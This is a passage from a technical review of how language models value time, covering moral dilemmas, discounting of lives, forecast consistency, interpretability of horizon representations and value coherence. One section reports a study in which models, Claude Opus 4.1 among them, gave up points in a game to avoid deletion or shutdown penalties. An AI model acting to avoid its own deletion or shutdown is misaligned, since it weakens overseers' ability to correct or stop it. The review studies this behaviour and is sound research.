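With that repair, the game could test whether a model values something for its own sake or for what comes later. Choices about money can't easily test this, because money is useful for many purposes. The game names only one goal, and once the game ends, the penalty has no connection to that goal.

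### Short-term against long-term in moral dilemmas

A moral dilemma has no points to maximise, and both options have some merit. Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh (2024), in *Right vs. Right*, tested 20 models on 1,730 such dilemmas. Their categories are four common conflicts described by the ethicist Rushworth Kidder: truth against loyalty, individual against community, justice against mercy, and short-term against long-term. In the last, an immediate need competes with keeping resources for the future.

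Yuan and colleagues asked about each dilemma in four ways. They asked the model either to choose between two actions or to say whether the first was better than the second, and they put each question with the actions in both orders. When asked to choose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the same action in both orders in 96.1 per cent of dilemmas, but it favoured the same action in all four versions in only 82.7 per cent. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 94.8 and 68.7 per cent. Rewording the question therefore changed more answers than reversing the order did.

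On the dilemmas about time, the models chose the long-term action in an average of 83.69 per cent of cases. That figure excludes every dilemma on which a model's four answers did not all match, as well as nine models that were inconsistent too often. These exclusions matter because a model that answered 70 of 100 dilemmas consistently, and chose the long-term action in 84 per cent of those, would have a firm long-term preference in only 59 of the 100.

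Two of the 20 models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, had also written the dilemmas and decided which action represented which value. They may have tended to make the long-term action sound wiser. If so, the tested models were partly responding to how the dilemmas were written.

Yuan and colleagues also added to the prompt a bad outcome for the action the model had chosen and a good one for the alternative. Across all four conflicts, GPT-4o changed its choice in 5.6 per cent of dilemmas and the small Qwen2-7B in 31.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues interpret the stability of larger models as a leaning towards deontology, the view that duties can hold whatever the results. The stability could equally mean that the added outcomes seldom contained anything the dilemma had not already implied.

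These prompts don't vary the time at which an outcome arrives. "Long-term" is a label for one of the actions, and the benefit might come in two years or in fifty. The study therefore shows which label models favoured in 2024, but it can't show whether their judgement changes when a harm is further in the future. The discounting experiments of Mazeika, Fish, Ross and Rios-Sialer and their colleagues do vary the delay, but only for money. Tests that keep the number of deaths fixed and change only the date appear to be rare.

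### How people value lives in the future

For decades, researchers have asked people to choose between saving lives now and saving more lives later. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households by telephone. In one question, respondents chose between two pollution programmes that cost the same, only one of which the government could afford. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. Sixty-eight per cent chose Programme A, according to Resources' *Discounting Human Lives*. The interviewers then changed the number of future lives, or in one survey the date, and asked again.

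| Years until the later lives are saved | Future lives equal to one life today, median | Annual discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 16.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 11.2% |
| 25 | 6 | 7.4% |
| 50 | 11 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 44 | 3.8% |

The rate falls as the delay grows, as it does under hyperbolic discounting. If people had applied the five-year rate over a century, they would have wanted about 20 million future lives for each life today. However, the rows come from three surveys, one national, one in Maryland and one in the Washington area. Different people answered about different delays, so the falling rate describes the public as a whole better than any one person.

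Responses also varied widely around the median. Forty-seven per cent of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in a hundred years. About 10 per cent would have saved fewer people in the future rather than more people now.

Some respondents gave reasons that would justify their answers. Among people in the Washington survey who always chose to save lives today, 31 per cent said technical progress would provide other ways to save people later, and 15 per cent said the future was uncertain. Cropper and colleagues point out that the first group may not have been answering the intended question, which was about the value of the lives, not the cost of saving them. The same doubt would apply to a model that explained its choices by citing technical progress.

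Respondents to the national survey also chose between a $10,000 prize now and a larger one later. Over five years, the median discount rate for money was 20 per cent, close to the 16.8 per cent for lives. That similarity is surprising, because the best reason for discounting money is that it can earn interest, which doesn't apply to lives in this question.

Economists have an argument for discounting costs and lives at the same rate. In 1983 Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin pointed out that a planner who discounts costs but not lives would always do better by investing the budget and saving more people later, and so would never spend it on saving anyone. The argument depends on the planner being free to wait and invest, but Cropper and colleagues' question fixes the cost and the number of lives in advance.

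For this reason, the same question would be useful to ask language models. A model that prefers $100 now to $105 next year may be reasoning about investment returns, but that reasoning can't explain a preference for saving 100 lives now over 105 next year. If a model discounted money and lives at the same rate, it would probably be applying a general habit of favouring whatever comes sooner.

An experimenter who wanted to compare the model with people would first have to decide which question to ask. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, gave 401 respondents several versions of the problem. Their answers depended on the version, and many versions showed no preference for the present generation.

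A British survey of nearly 10,000 people, *Do people favour policies that protect future generations*, likewise found less favouritism towards the present. Respondents chose between three policies that divided the benefits differently between their own generation, their children's and their grandchildren's. Only a minority chose the policy that did most for their own generation, whether the policies saved lives or prevented floods.

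In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) measured time horizons directly, as the number of 25-year generations people take into account. Across five studies with 3,876 Americans, most participants thought that collective decisions should consider about nine future generations. Roughly 20 per cent, whose concern for others does not fall with distance in time, said about 19 generations on average. The question began by calling the protection of future generations a universal value, which may have encouraged higher answers.

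In another of these studies, participants rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Most people's average rating fell below 1 at the eighth generation, while the impartial minority's stayed above 1 for all 50. When participants instead had 100 points to divide among the generations, they gave more than half to the present one. People's concern for the future therefore looks narrower when they have to trade it off against concern for the present.

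Law and colleagues also extended how far into the future participants' concern reached. One group imagined picking up broken glass on a hiking trail to protect later walkers, then reflected on arguments that future people matter regardless of when they live. Their concern extended about 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 years in the group that did not do the exercise. A model that changed its answer after reading such a text would be responding as these participants did, and reflection on a moral argument is a better reason to change an answer than a reordering of the options.

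### Forecasts for successive dates

Nobody can prove that it is wrong to value one life today as much as 11 lives in fifty years. Forecasts are easier to judge because the rules of probability limit how an answer may change with the date, regardless of the forecaster's values.

Suppose the question is whether people will land on Mars by the end of 2030, and then whether they will do so by the end of 2035. Every course of events in which they land by 2030 is also one in which they have landed by 2035. The second probability is the first plus whatever chance the extra five years add:

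P(by 2035) = P(by 2030) + P(after 2030 but by 2035)

The last term can't be negative, so the probability for 2035 can't be lower than the probability for 2030. If a forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of a landing by 2030, and a 20 per cent chance of one in the following five years if there has been none by then, the forecast for 2035 must be 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44 per cent.

Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance of the landing by 2030 and 35 per cent by 2035, and will buy or sell bets at those prices, each paying $1 if the landing happens by its date. A trader sells the model the 2030 bet for 40 cents and buys the 2035 bet from it for 35 cents. If the landing happens by 2030, the trader pays out $1 and receives $1. If it happens after 2035 or never, neither bet pays. The trader makes five cents in both cases, and $1.05 if the landing happens between the two dates.

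In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested a closely related rule on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They asked about quantities instead of probabilities, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year, or what the men's 100-metre record will be. The number of climbers can't fall over time, and the record time can't rise unless officials annul a record. For each of 50 questions, they requested forecasts for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The models reasoned before answering, and the researchers used the median of several runs.

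They scored each set of five forecasts with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years. It is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For quantities that should fall, the expected order is reversed. The violation score is

(1 − ρ) / 2

which runs from 0 for a perfect order to 1 for a completely reversed one. To take invented figures, suppose that a model forecasts 12,000 Everest climbers by 2025, then 13,500, 15,000, 14,000 and 13,000. From smallest to largest, the forecasts rank 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, while the years rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 14, so with five forecasts

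ρ = 1 − (6 × 14) / (5 × 24) = 0.3

and the violation is 0.35. Fluri and colleagues call a violation strong when it is above 0.2.

| Model | Strong violations | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.0% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 0.11 |

GPT-4 therefore gave badly disordered forecasts on 8 of the 50 questions. The cut-off of 0.2 is lenient. If two neighbouring forecasts swap places and the rest are in order, the violation is only 0.05, although such a series is just as impossible. The lenience is useful because a model may reasonably expect a record to stand for many years and so repeat a forecast, which lowers ρ. A series that never moves in the wrong direction and changes at least once scores at most 0.15, so it never counts as a strong violation. The models contradicted themselves at least as often as the two percentages indicate.

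Random variation between runs probably explains only a small part of this. In a different test, on paraphrases, Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions as a control and found that randomness accounted for less than 20 per cent of the strong violations. Both models date from 2023, and the improvement from one to the other was large, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Their successor study, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, works with probabilities. One of its ten checks covers any two events of which the first implies the second, and an event by 2030 and the same event by 2035 are such a pair. The score is the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market that starts from the model's probabilities. If the model gives p for the earlier date and a lower number, q, for the later one, the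 profit works out as

−2 ln(√(p × q) + √((1 − p) × (1 − q)))

Paleka and colleagues count a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. This tolerance allows for small differences when a model answers the same question twice. The Mars forecasts of 40 and 35 per cent give 0.003 and would pass. Forecasts of 50 and 40 per cent would just fail, at 0.0102. A fall from 6 to 1 per cent is five points, the same as in the Mars forecasts, but it gives 0.022 and clearly fails. This is sensible because the forecaster has cut the probability to a sixth.

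Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate on average across the models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, though some consistency checks predicted accuracy much better than others. They also built a system that asks a model related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent. This improved results on the checks it adjusted for, but not on the other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

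A forecaster can also pass the comparison of dates by ignoring them. A model that gives 50 per cent for 2030, 2035 and 2100 never breaks the rule, because the rule allows the probability to stay the same. Another of the ten checks would detect this by asking a third question, whether the event will happen by 2035 but not by 2030. The answer must equal the difference between the other two, so a model that gave 50 per cent for both dates must answer zero. Any other answer shows that it ignored the dates.

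## How a model represents the horizon internally

A model that gives the same forecast for 2030 and 2035 may have lost the date early in its calculations, or it may have retained the date throughout without it affecting the answer. These cases can't be distinguished from the answers alone, but anyone with the model's weights can examine the intermediate steps. Rios-Sialer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model that mostly chose by the order of the options when the deadline was one to five years away.

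### Activations and three ways to study them

The model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of 2,560 numbers, called activations, which 36 layers update one after another. In each layer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's numbers separately. The last token's final numbers determine the probability of each possible next token.

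| Method | What the researcher does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Trains a simple classifier on the activations | Can a weighted sum of these numbers reveal a given piece of information? |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another | Does this part of the network affect the choice? |
| Steering vector | Adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations while the model runs | Does a push in this direction change the output as intended? |

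A probe can find information that no later layer uses, so high accuracy doesn't show that the information affects the answer. Patching does show an effect, but only for the difference between the two prompts compared. Adding a steering vector may change the output even if the model doesn't rely on that direction without steering.

### Horizons in order, from seconds to centuries

Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activations for their 4,588 investment prompts, which had horizons from one second to five centuries or no horizon at all. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activations vary most, in descending order. At key tokens, the first direction accounted for 44 to 71 per cent of the variation.

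The prompts formed groups along this direction in order of horizon, from seconds to centuries. The analysis did not use the horizon labels, so the order comes from the activations. That order may still largely reflect ordinary word use, since texts that mention seconds are more likely to mention minutes than centuries.

The researchers also describe the arrangement as curved. They base this on two-dimensional views of a 2,560-dimensional space, and they warn that such views can distort the shape.

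The direction that encodes the horizon seems to change along the prompt. The shortest horizons had the most negative values at the end of the instruction to select an option and the most positive values at the end of the formatting instructions. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The researchers matched signs between neighbouring layers or tokens, but that doesn't make the signs comparable between separate plots.

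Comparing layers gives firmer evidence that the representation changes. At the end of the user's turn, the main direction in layers 0 to 12 differs substantially from the one in layer 18 and above, by more than a change of sign. Training a horizon probe at one token and testing it at another would show whether the representation also changes between positions in the prompt.

### From a horizon to a choice

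Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that the model turns the graded horizon into a choice between the sooner and later payment over the four tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. These tokens are a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens the next turn and the word "assistant". At the first token, the activations were ordered by horizon, but prompts that led to the sooner payment overlapped with prompts that led to the later one. By the fourth, the two groups were clearly separated. The output of the attention components showed the same progression, so the researchers attribute the conversion to attention.

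The model may already have chosen by the first token, even though the activations overlap there. Principal component analysis finds only the largest differences between activations and can miss a smaller one that decides the answer. In another part of the same study, the analysis showed no separation between short-term and long-term texts, though a probe could tell them apart almost perfectly.

The separation that follows is also hard to attribute to the conversion. The two groups were already separable in the first layer at the line break just after the word "assistant". That layer has access only to the raw words of the prompt, because it cannot receive the results that later layers compute at earlier tokens. Something in the wording must therefore predict the choice, perhaps the horizon itself or the order of the options.

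Patching gives better evidence about cause. The researchers patched the pair of prompts from the opening example, in which a sentence setting an eight-month horizon switched the model's choice from the $500,000 to the $20,000. They ran the prompt without the sentence, copied in activations from the run with it, and measured how much of the difference came back:

recovery = (y_patched − y_without) / (y_with − y_without)

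Here y is the model's score for the $20,000 minus its score for the $500,000. In a hypothetical example where y is 4 with the sentence and −6 without it, a patch that raises y to −1 has a recovery of 0.5.

At the last token before the answer, copying the activations that enter layer 20 recovered about a tenth of the difference, while copying those that enter layer 24 recovered nearly all of it, so the model makes this choice between those two layers. The researchers also ran the patch in reverse, copying activations from the prompt without the sentence into the run with it, which did the most damage at the words that state the horizon. Attention patches worked almost only around the start of the reply, near the words "I choose:". These results fit the idea that attention retrieves the deadline when the model is about to answer, though they don't single out the four tokens between the turns.

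Across 71 pairs of prompts, replacing the output of layer 24's attention component undid about 56 per cent of the difference between the two answers. Replacing the output of any other single attention or MLP component undid no more than half.

The same component ranked first in a task without money, in which the model classified goals such as "cook a warm dinner for the family" as short-term or long-term. Layer 24 may handle time in general, or it may carry the answer to the end of the prompt in any two-way question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave both possibilities open. Patching a choice unrelated to time, such as which of two cities is larger, would help distinguish them.

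They repeated the patching on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In every model, attention had its largest effect about 60 to 70 per cent of the way through the layers. But the best single attention layer restored around 90 per cent of the difference in the smallest models and only 18 to 30 per cent in those with 4 billion parameters or more. The figures for the smallest models are unreliable because some of them barely distinguished the two prompts. But the low recovery in the larger models suggests that no single attention layer determines their choice.

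### Stated and unstated horizons

Both prompts stated a horizon in 57 of the 71 pairs, and neither did in ten. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the two groups and concluded that a stated horizon engages more of the network. When the prompts stated a horizon, patching had broad effects on attention in layers 21 to 24 and on the MLPs, but when they didn't, the effect was mostly confined to attention in layers 21 and 22.

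The main measure was entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and four give 1.39. Patching the MLPs raised entropy to about 1.4 when both prompts stated a horizon, but only to about 0.3 when neither did.

Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion. The two groups may also differ in how strongly the model's answers disagreed. Entropy rises most when a patch moves the model halfway from one answer to the other, so if the answers in the ten pairs were already closer together, the same mechanism would have produced a smaller rise. This is plausible because without a horizon this model nearly always prefers the later payment.

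Rios-Sialer and colleagues interpret the figure of 1.4 as genuine uncertainty between the two answers, but a model that split its probability only between "a" and "b" could not exceed 0.69. The patched model must have given substantial probability to tokens that were not valid answers. Some of the effect may therefore come from forcing the network into a state that no real prompt would produce.

### Reading the direction and pushing along it

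The probes used different texts, each pairing a question with one of two answers. For example, "Organizational focus should be on" came with either "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". Rios-Sialer and colleagues read the activations at the answer's last token and trained a probe in each layer to label the answer short-term or long-term.

The probe was most accurate at layer 26, where it made one mistake on 120 test texts (99.2 per cent accuracy). Accuracy was above 95 per cent from about layer 17 onwards, so layer 26 beat the other late layers by at most a few texts.

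The probe labelled an answer the model had just read, not a choice the model was making, although the researchers call it a probe of temporal preference. Its accuracy was already about 80 per cent in the first layer, so much of the distinction can be detected from the words alone.

The probe also correctly labelled more than 95 per cent of a second set of texts, in which the answers mentioned times such as "this quarter" and "20 years", so it must have learned something more general than the vocabulary of the first set. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both sets, and long-term answers may sound more strategic in both, so the probe may partly detect the difference between routine work and strategy.

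To make a steering vector, the researchers subtracted the average activations for short-term answers from those for long-term answers at layer 26. They scaled the result, v, to length 1 and added it to the activations, h, at every token of a chosen layer:

h → h + α × v

A positive strength α pushes towards the long term and a negative one towards the short term. Before scaling, the difference between the averages had a length of 30.3, so a strength of 50 is about 1.65 times the natural gap between the two kinds of text.

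Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. On 20 test prompts, steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 multiplied the relative odds of the long-term answer over the short-term one by about 3.4. This factor is per token, because the underlying score averages over the tokens of each answer. If both answers were five tokens long, the relative odds of the whole answers would increase by a factor of 3.4^5, or about 450. At a strength of 60, the model's text became incoherent.

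Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that the best layers for reading and for steering differ because the model is still computing its answer at layers 19 to 22 and has finished by layer 26, where the result is easy to read but hard to change. Another possible reason is that activations usually grow larger from layer to layer, so a steering vector of fixed size is relatively weaker in later layers. The lower limit of 19 is also uncertain, because the researchers tested no earlier layer, and layer 19 did as well as any other at a steering strength of 20.

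They also steered the model's replies to 13 open questions, such as what a team should focus on during a major organisational challenge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each reply from −10 for short-term thinking to 10 for long-term thinking. Steering at layer 22 with a strength of 50 raised the average rating by 2.2 points in one direction and lowered it by 4.0 in the other. At layer 26 the changes were 1.0 and 0.1. The researchers didn't check these ratings against human judgements, and they instructed Claude to count words about time when rating. A steered model could therefore get a higher rating by using words such as "resilient" and "future-ready" without giving different advice.

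### Steering a larger model's choices about money

*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* extends the method to choices about money, which the earlier steering tests did not cover. It uses Qwen3-32B, which has eight times as many parameters as the earlier model. The researchers again trained probes on short-term and long-term answers and steered with the resulting direction. Steering changed the model's answers to similar questions and strongly shifted its indifference point between smaller-sooner and larger-later payments either way. The direction therefore affects more than the kind of text used to find it.

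A shifted indifference point can mean that the model has become more patient or that it has become biased towards any option that comes later. The invented model described earlier needed $1,500 in a year to give up $1,000 now, and its preference for waiting depended on −9 + 6m, where m is the later sum in thousands of dollars. If steering simply added 3.6 to that expression, the indifference point would fall to $900, and the model would wait a year for $950 rather than take $1,000 now. A more patient model would accept a smaller premium for waiting, but it would never wait to receive less than $1,000. Offering later sums below the immediate one would distinguish patience from bias.

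Moderate steering also improved a measure of planning on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model plans trips under constraints such as a budget. This is harder to explain as a change of vocabulary, since a plan's tone doesn't affect whether it meets its constraints. But the improvement may not come from a longer horizon, because steering could also make the model more thorough in other ways.

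### Distant years look alike

People notice the difference between one and two kilograms more easily than the difference between 50 and 51. According to the Weber–Fechner law, perceived size grows with the logarithm of physical size. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models treat time similarly. Twelve models rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1.

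They compared the ratings with several measures of distance. One of them assumes that a model judges years by how far they are from the present. For two years i and j on the same side of 2025, that distance is

d = |ln|2025 − i| − ln|2025 − j||

By this measure, 2030 and 2035 are 0.69 apart, while 2125 and 2130 are 0.05 apart. The measure fitted the ratings of most models best, especially the larger ones. Li and colleagues assumed a reference year of 2025. When they estimated it from the ratings instead, they got 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B.

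The compression also appeared inside the ten models with open weights. Li and colleagues found neurons that responded more to a number when the prompt called it a year. In several models, the average activity of these neurons was lowest near the present and rose roughly with the logarithm of the distance from it. The logarithmic fit was close in the best layers of the large models and looser elsewhere.

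Compression of this kind could, in principle, produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a chooser discounts exponentially, but over perceived time, which grows as ln(1 + cD) with the real delay D. The value of a delayed amount A is then

V = A × e^(−r × ln(1 + cD)) = A / (1 + cD)^r

When r is 1, this is exactly the hyperbolic formula, with c as the discount rate k. A model's hyperbolic curve could therefore come from compressing time, calculating simple interest, or imitating human answers.

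No experiment yet connects the two. Li and colleagues asked models to rate the similarity of calendar years, rather than to make choices about delays. Their models may also rate 2300 and 2350 as similar because hardly any text distinguishes them. The researchers found support for this explanation in separate models that represent only the meaning of text, where years were also arranged nonlinearly. The horizon experiment on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 doesn't provide the connection either, because its evidence concerns the order of the horizons, which is the same whether or not the model compresses the distances between them.

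### An encoded horizon and an incoherent choice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that their model represents time in detail but loses that detail when it chooses. Their results support this in one respect, since the activations place horizons in order but the choices at one to five years do not follow that order.

To choose a payment that meets a deadline, a model has to represent the horizon and also compare it with the date of each payment. The ordered activations show that the model represents "five years" as longer than "one year", but they don't show that it has worked out that a payment in ten years would miss a five-year deadline. If it never makes this comparison, its failure to meet the deadline is a failure of reasoning rather than a failure to act on a correct conclusion.

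A researcher could test this directly by training a linear probe to predict whether the later payment arrives by the deadline, using prompts that vary both dates so that neither date alone gives the answer. If the probe succeeded on prompts where the model chose the later payment even though it missed the deadline, the information would be present but unused. If the probe failed, the model probably would not have worked out the answer, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

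The patching results show that the words of the deadline can change the model's choice, so it is also too strong to say that the model doesn't use the horizon at all. Its failures come at one, two and five years. Even if the activations arrange horizons in order from seconds to centuries, these three could be too close together for their differences to affect the choice, so the activations need a separate analysis between one and five years.

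Rios-Sialer and colleagues see the same gap in another kind of information. In the same layers, a probe could detect an earlier mistake in a chain of arithmetic steps with about 95 per cent accuracy, although this information had little effect on the model's confidence in its output. They suggest that the gap is a general feature of this part of the network, but it could equally be a feature of probes in general.

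Steering doesn't show that the unused detail about the horizon can be recovered. Steering towards the long term by a constant amount would make the model choose the later payment more often at both five and twenty years, which is wrong at five years because the payment arrives after the horizon. To test whether the model uses its representation of the horizon, a researcher would have to move the activations from "five years" towards "twelve years" and check whether the choice switches as the horizon passes the payment date.

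All the evidence about deadlines comes from one model with 4 billion parameters and one kind of investment question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose this model partly because it never writes out its reasoning, which keeps the tokens of two prompts aligned for patching. A model that writes out its reasoning may restate the deadline and then use that text, so it could meet deadlines through a different mechanism. The most useful comparison would be with a model that passes the deadline test, but only commercial models passed it in their study, and outside researchers cannot inspect those models' activations.

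## Whether unstable answers express preferences

Anyone without access to a model's activations has to judge from its answers whether they express a preference. Four explanations fit at least some of the instability. The models may have stable values with some noise, have no unified preferences, follow rules of thumb triggered by something in the prompt, or form a preference only when asked for one.

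### Stable values behind the noise

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models have stable values, and their discount curves are only a small part of their evidence. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer to be true.

The first test was for transitivity. A chooser who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. Preferring z to x instead creates a cycle. Tossing a coin for each of the three comparisons would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. The largest models produced cycles less than 1 per cent of the time.

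They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1 and the model should choose x in 84 per cent of runs. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

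These results show that the choices are far from random, but a good fit is limited evidence of values, because a simple rule can produce one. A model that always picked the longer description would never produce a cycle, and a utility equal to the number of words would fit its choices perfectly. The same is true of a model that always takes the earlier payment. Choices that extended sensibly to new cases would be better evidence. If they don't extend that way, or if more capable models do no better on new cases than weaker ones, that counts against the idea that stable values emerge with scale.

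### Separate triggers, rules of thumb and preferences made to order

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude from their game of points and penalties that current models lack unified preferences. They suggest that different threats trigger separate processes, which sometimes contradict each other. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, gave up points to avoid deletion and ignored nearly everything else. Telling models that the game was about to end also did not generally reduce their aversion to the penalties. But a player with unified preferences would behave like Opus 4.1 if it cared a great deal about survival and hardly at all about the rest.

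Models' switching points could be used for a sharper test of whether they have a single scale of value. At a switching point, avoiding the penalty is worth exactly the one extra point the model could have earned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched at a 45 per cent risk of deletion and at a shutdown rated 3 out of 10. If it has a single scale of value, it should be roughly indifferent between those two penalties, and it should prefer a shutdown rated 2 to an 80 per cent risk of deletion. An experimenter could offer it that choice directly. If such predictions held for most pairs of penalties, the claim that models lack unified preferences would be hard to defend.

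A model that follows a rule of thumb answers from some cue in the prompt, whatever the outcomes are worth. This best explains Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices when the deadline was two years away, since it reversed its choice every time the options swapped places. If a model follows such a rule, its answer should also stay the same when the outcomes change but the cue does not. So it would be evidence against a rule of thumb if the later payment was due in four years and a model switched to it when the horizon reached four years, and still did so when the prompt gave the horizon as 48 months.

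Many psychologists hold that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had. Someone who has never thought about what a year's wait is worth has to work it out from whatever comes to mind, and a different question brings different things to mind. A model could do something similar with the considerations in its prompt. This would explain why the models tested by Fish and colleagues applied a given interest rate almost perfectly but chose less regularly when they had to supply their own. It would also explain why GPT-4's reasoning included assumptions about risk and unpaid bills that the prompt never mentioned.

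The account fails if differently worded questions yield the same discount rate, because the questions would then be measuring something stable. It also poorly explains cases where a model's written reasoning argues for one option but its answer names the other, as happened with Qwen3-4B and the $14.

### A test with seven-step ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences extend to new cases. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the set Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. The instructions give the example of a generator whose quality goes from poor to excellent. The original outcome is step 4 on this seven-step scale.

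A badly written ladder would make a sensible model look incoherent, so GPT-5.5 checked all 146 candidates. To stay in, a ladder had to pass three tests:

- GPT-5.5 preferred the higher step in at least 95 per cent of direct comparisons between steps.
- It put all seven steps in exactly the intended order.
- It found no strong evidence that most of the steps changed something besides the chosen property.

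The last test was lenient because it kept ladders whose results were inconclusive. Only nine ladders passed it cleanly, and 115 were inconclusive. Counting inconclusive results as passes, 100 ladders passed all three tests.

The experimenters then compared every step with 30 fixed statements on other subjects, 20 times each, with half of the runs in each order. For one ladder and one statement, this gives seven win rates, p₁ to p₇. The curve is strictly monotone if no step up the ladder lowers the win rate:

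p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

A curve with win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 passes. If the fifth rate were 0.48 instead of 0.65, the curve would fail, because the model would have chosen an improved outcome slightly less often than the original. Each model produces 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass. Ajayi and colleagues also used a Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which checks whether the win rate tends to rise along the ladder by more than chance would explain.

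| Model | Monotone, no reasoning | Monotone, with reasoning | Significant rise, no reasoning | Significant rise, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

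Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the standard GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than the standard model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly above GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model's values more coherent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models considerably, made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and lowered GLM's score.

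The failures can't be explained by models disagreeing with how the ladders rank their steps. When GPT-5.4 without reasoning compared two steps of the same ladder directly, it chose the better one 99.0 per cent of the time. The better step sometimes did worse only when the steps were compared with outside statements.

### What the ladder scores leave open

A model can score low while slipping on a small share of steps, because each curve has six steps and a single slip fails the whole curve. If slips were independent, GPT-5.4's score of 41.3 per cent would correspond to slips on about 14 per cent of steps, and Mini's 74.3 per cent to slips on about 5 per cent.

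A model can slip without its preferences forming a cycle. If it picks an outcome over a fixed statement in 90 per cent of runs and the improved outcome in only 80 per cent, the curve fails, but the model still prefers both versions to the statement. The scores are therefore compatible with the very low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues report. Cycles are also less likely when outcomes differ widely in value. Two outcomes from a varied set of 500 often do, while neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together by design. The two studies disagree more about how coherent a model's choices must be to count as values than about how models behave.

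A high score can also mislead, because a flat curve passes. A model that answered "A" to every question would have a win rate of 0.5 at all seven steps and score 100 per cent. Opus 4.6 has the highest score, and its win rates barely rise along the ladders on average. Some flatness is reasonable, since getting a slightly nicer parrot shouldn't be preferred to ending a famine. But the score doesn't separate coherence from indifference to what varies along the ladder.

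In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of curves that were monotone but lowered the share with a significant rise, so part of the improvement may come from curves that went flat. For Nano, the published percentages are enough to establish that reasoning increased the share of curves that were both monotone and significantly rising. That share was at most 25.3 per cent without reasoning and at least 35.0 per cent with it, since the two separate shares with reasoning, 58.2 and 76.8 per cent, add up to 35.0 more than 100. For Mini and the standard model, the possible ranges overlap, so the gain could be smaller than it appears.

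Ajayi and colleagues also argue that random error can't explain the failures, because it would be spread evenly across subjects. Without reasoning, models averaged 68 per cent on life and species and 38 per cent on personal freedom. But the first category contains only four ladders and the second only three, and the same amount of noise causes more failures where the steps are smaller. I would want many more ladders per subject before concluding much from the difference.

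### Ladders of time

Ajayi and colleagues don't describe any ladder that varies time, and their rules made one unlikely. They asked for changes in quality or magnitude rather than number, and they left out work activities, books and video games because more time spent on these isn't steadily better. Their result therefore isn't direct evidence about delays or horizons.

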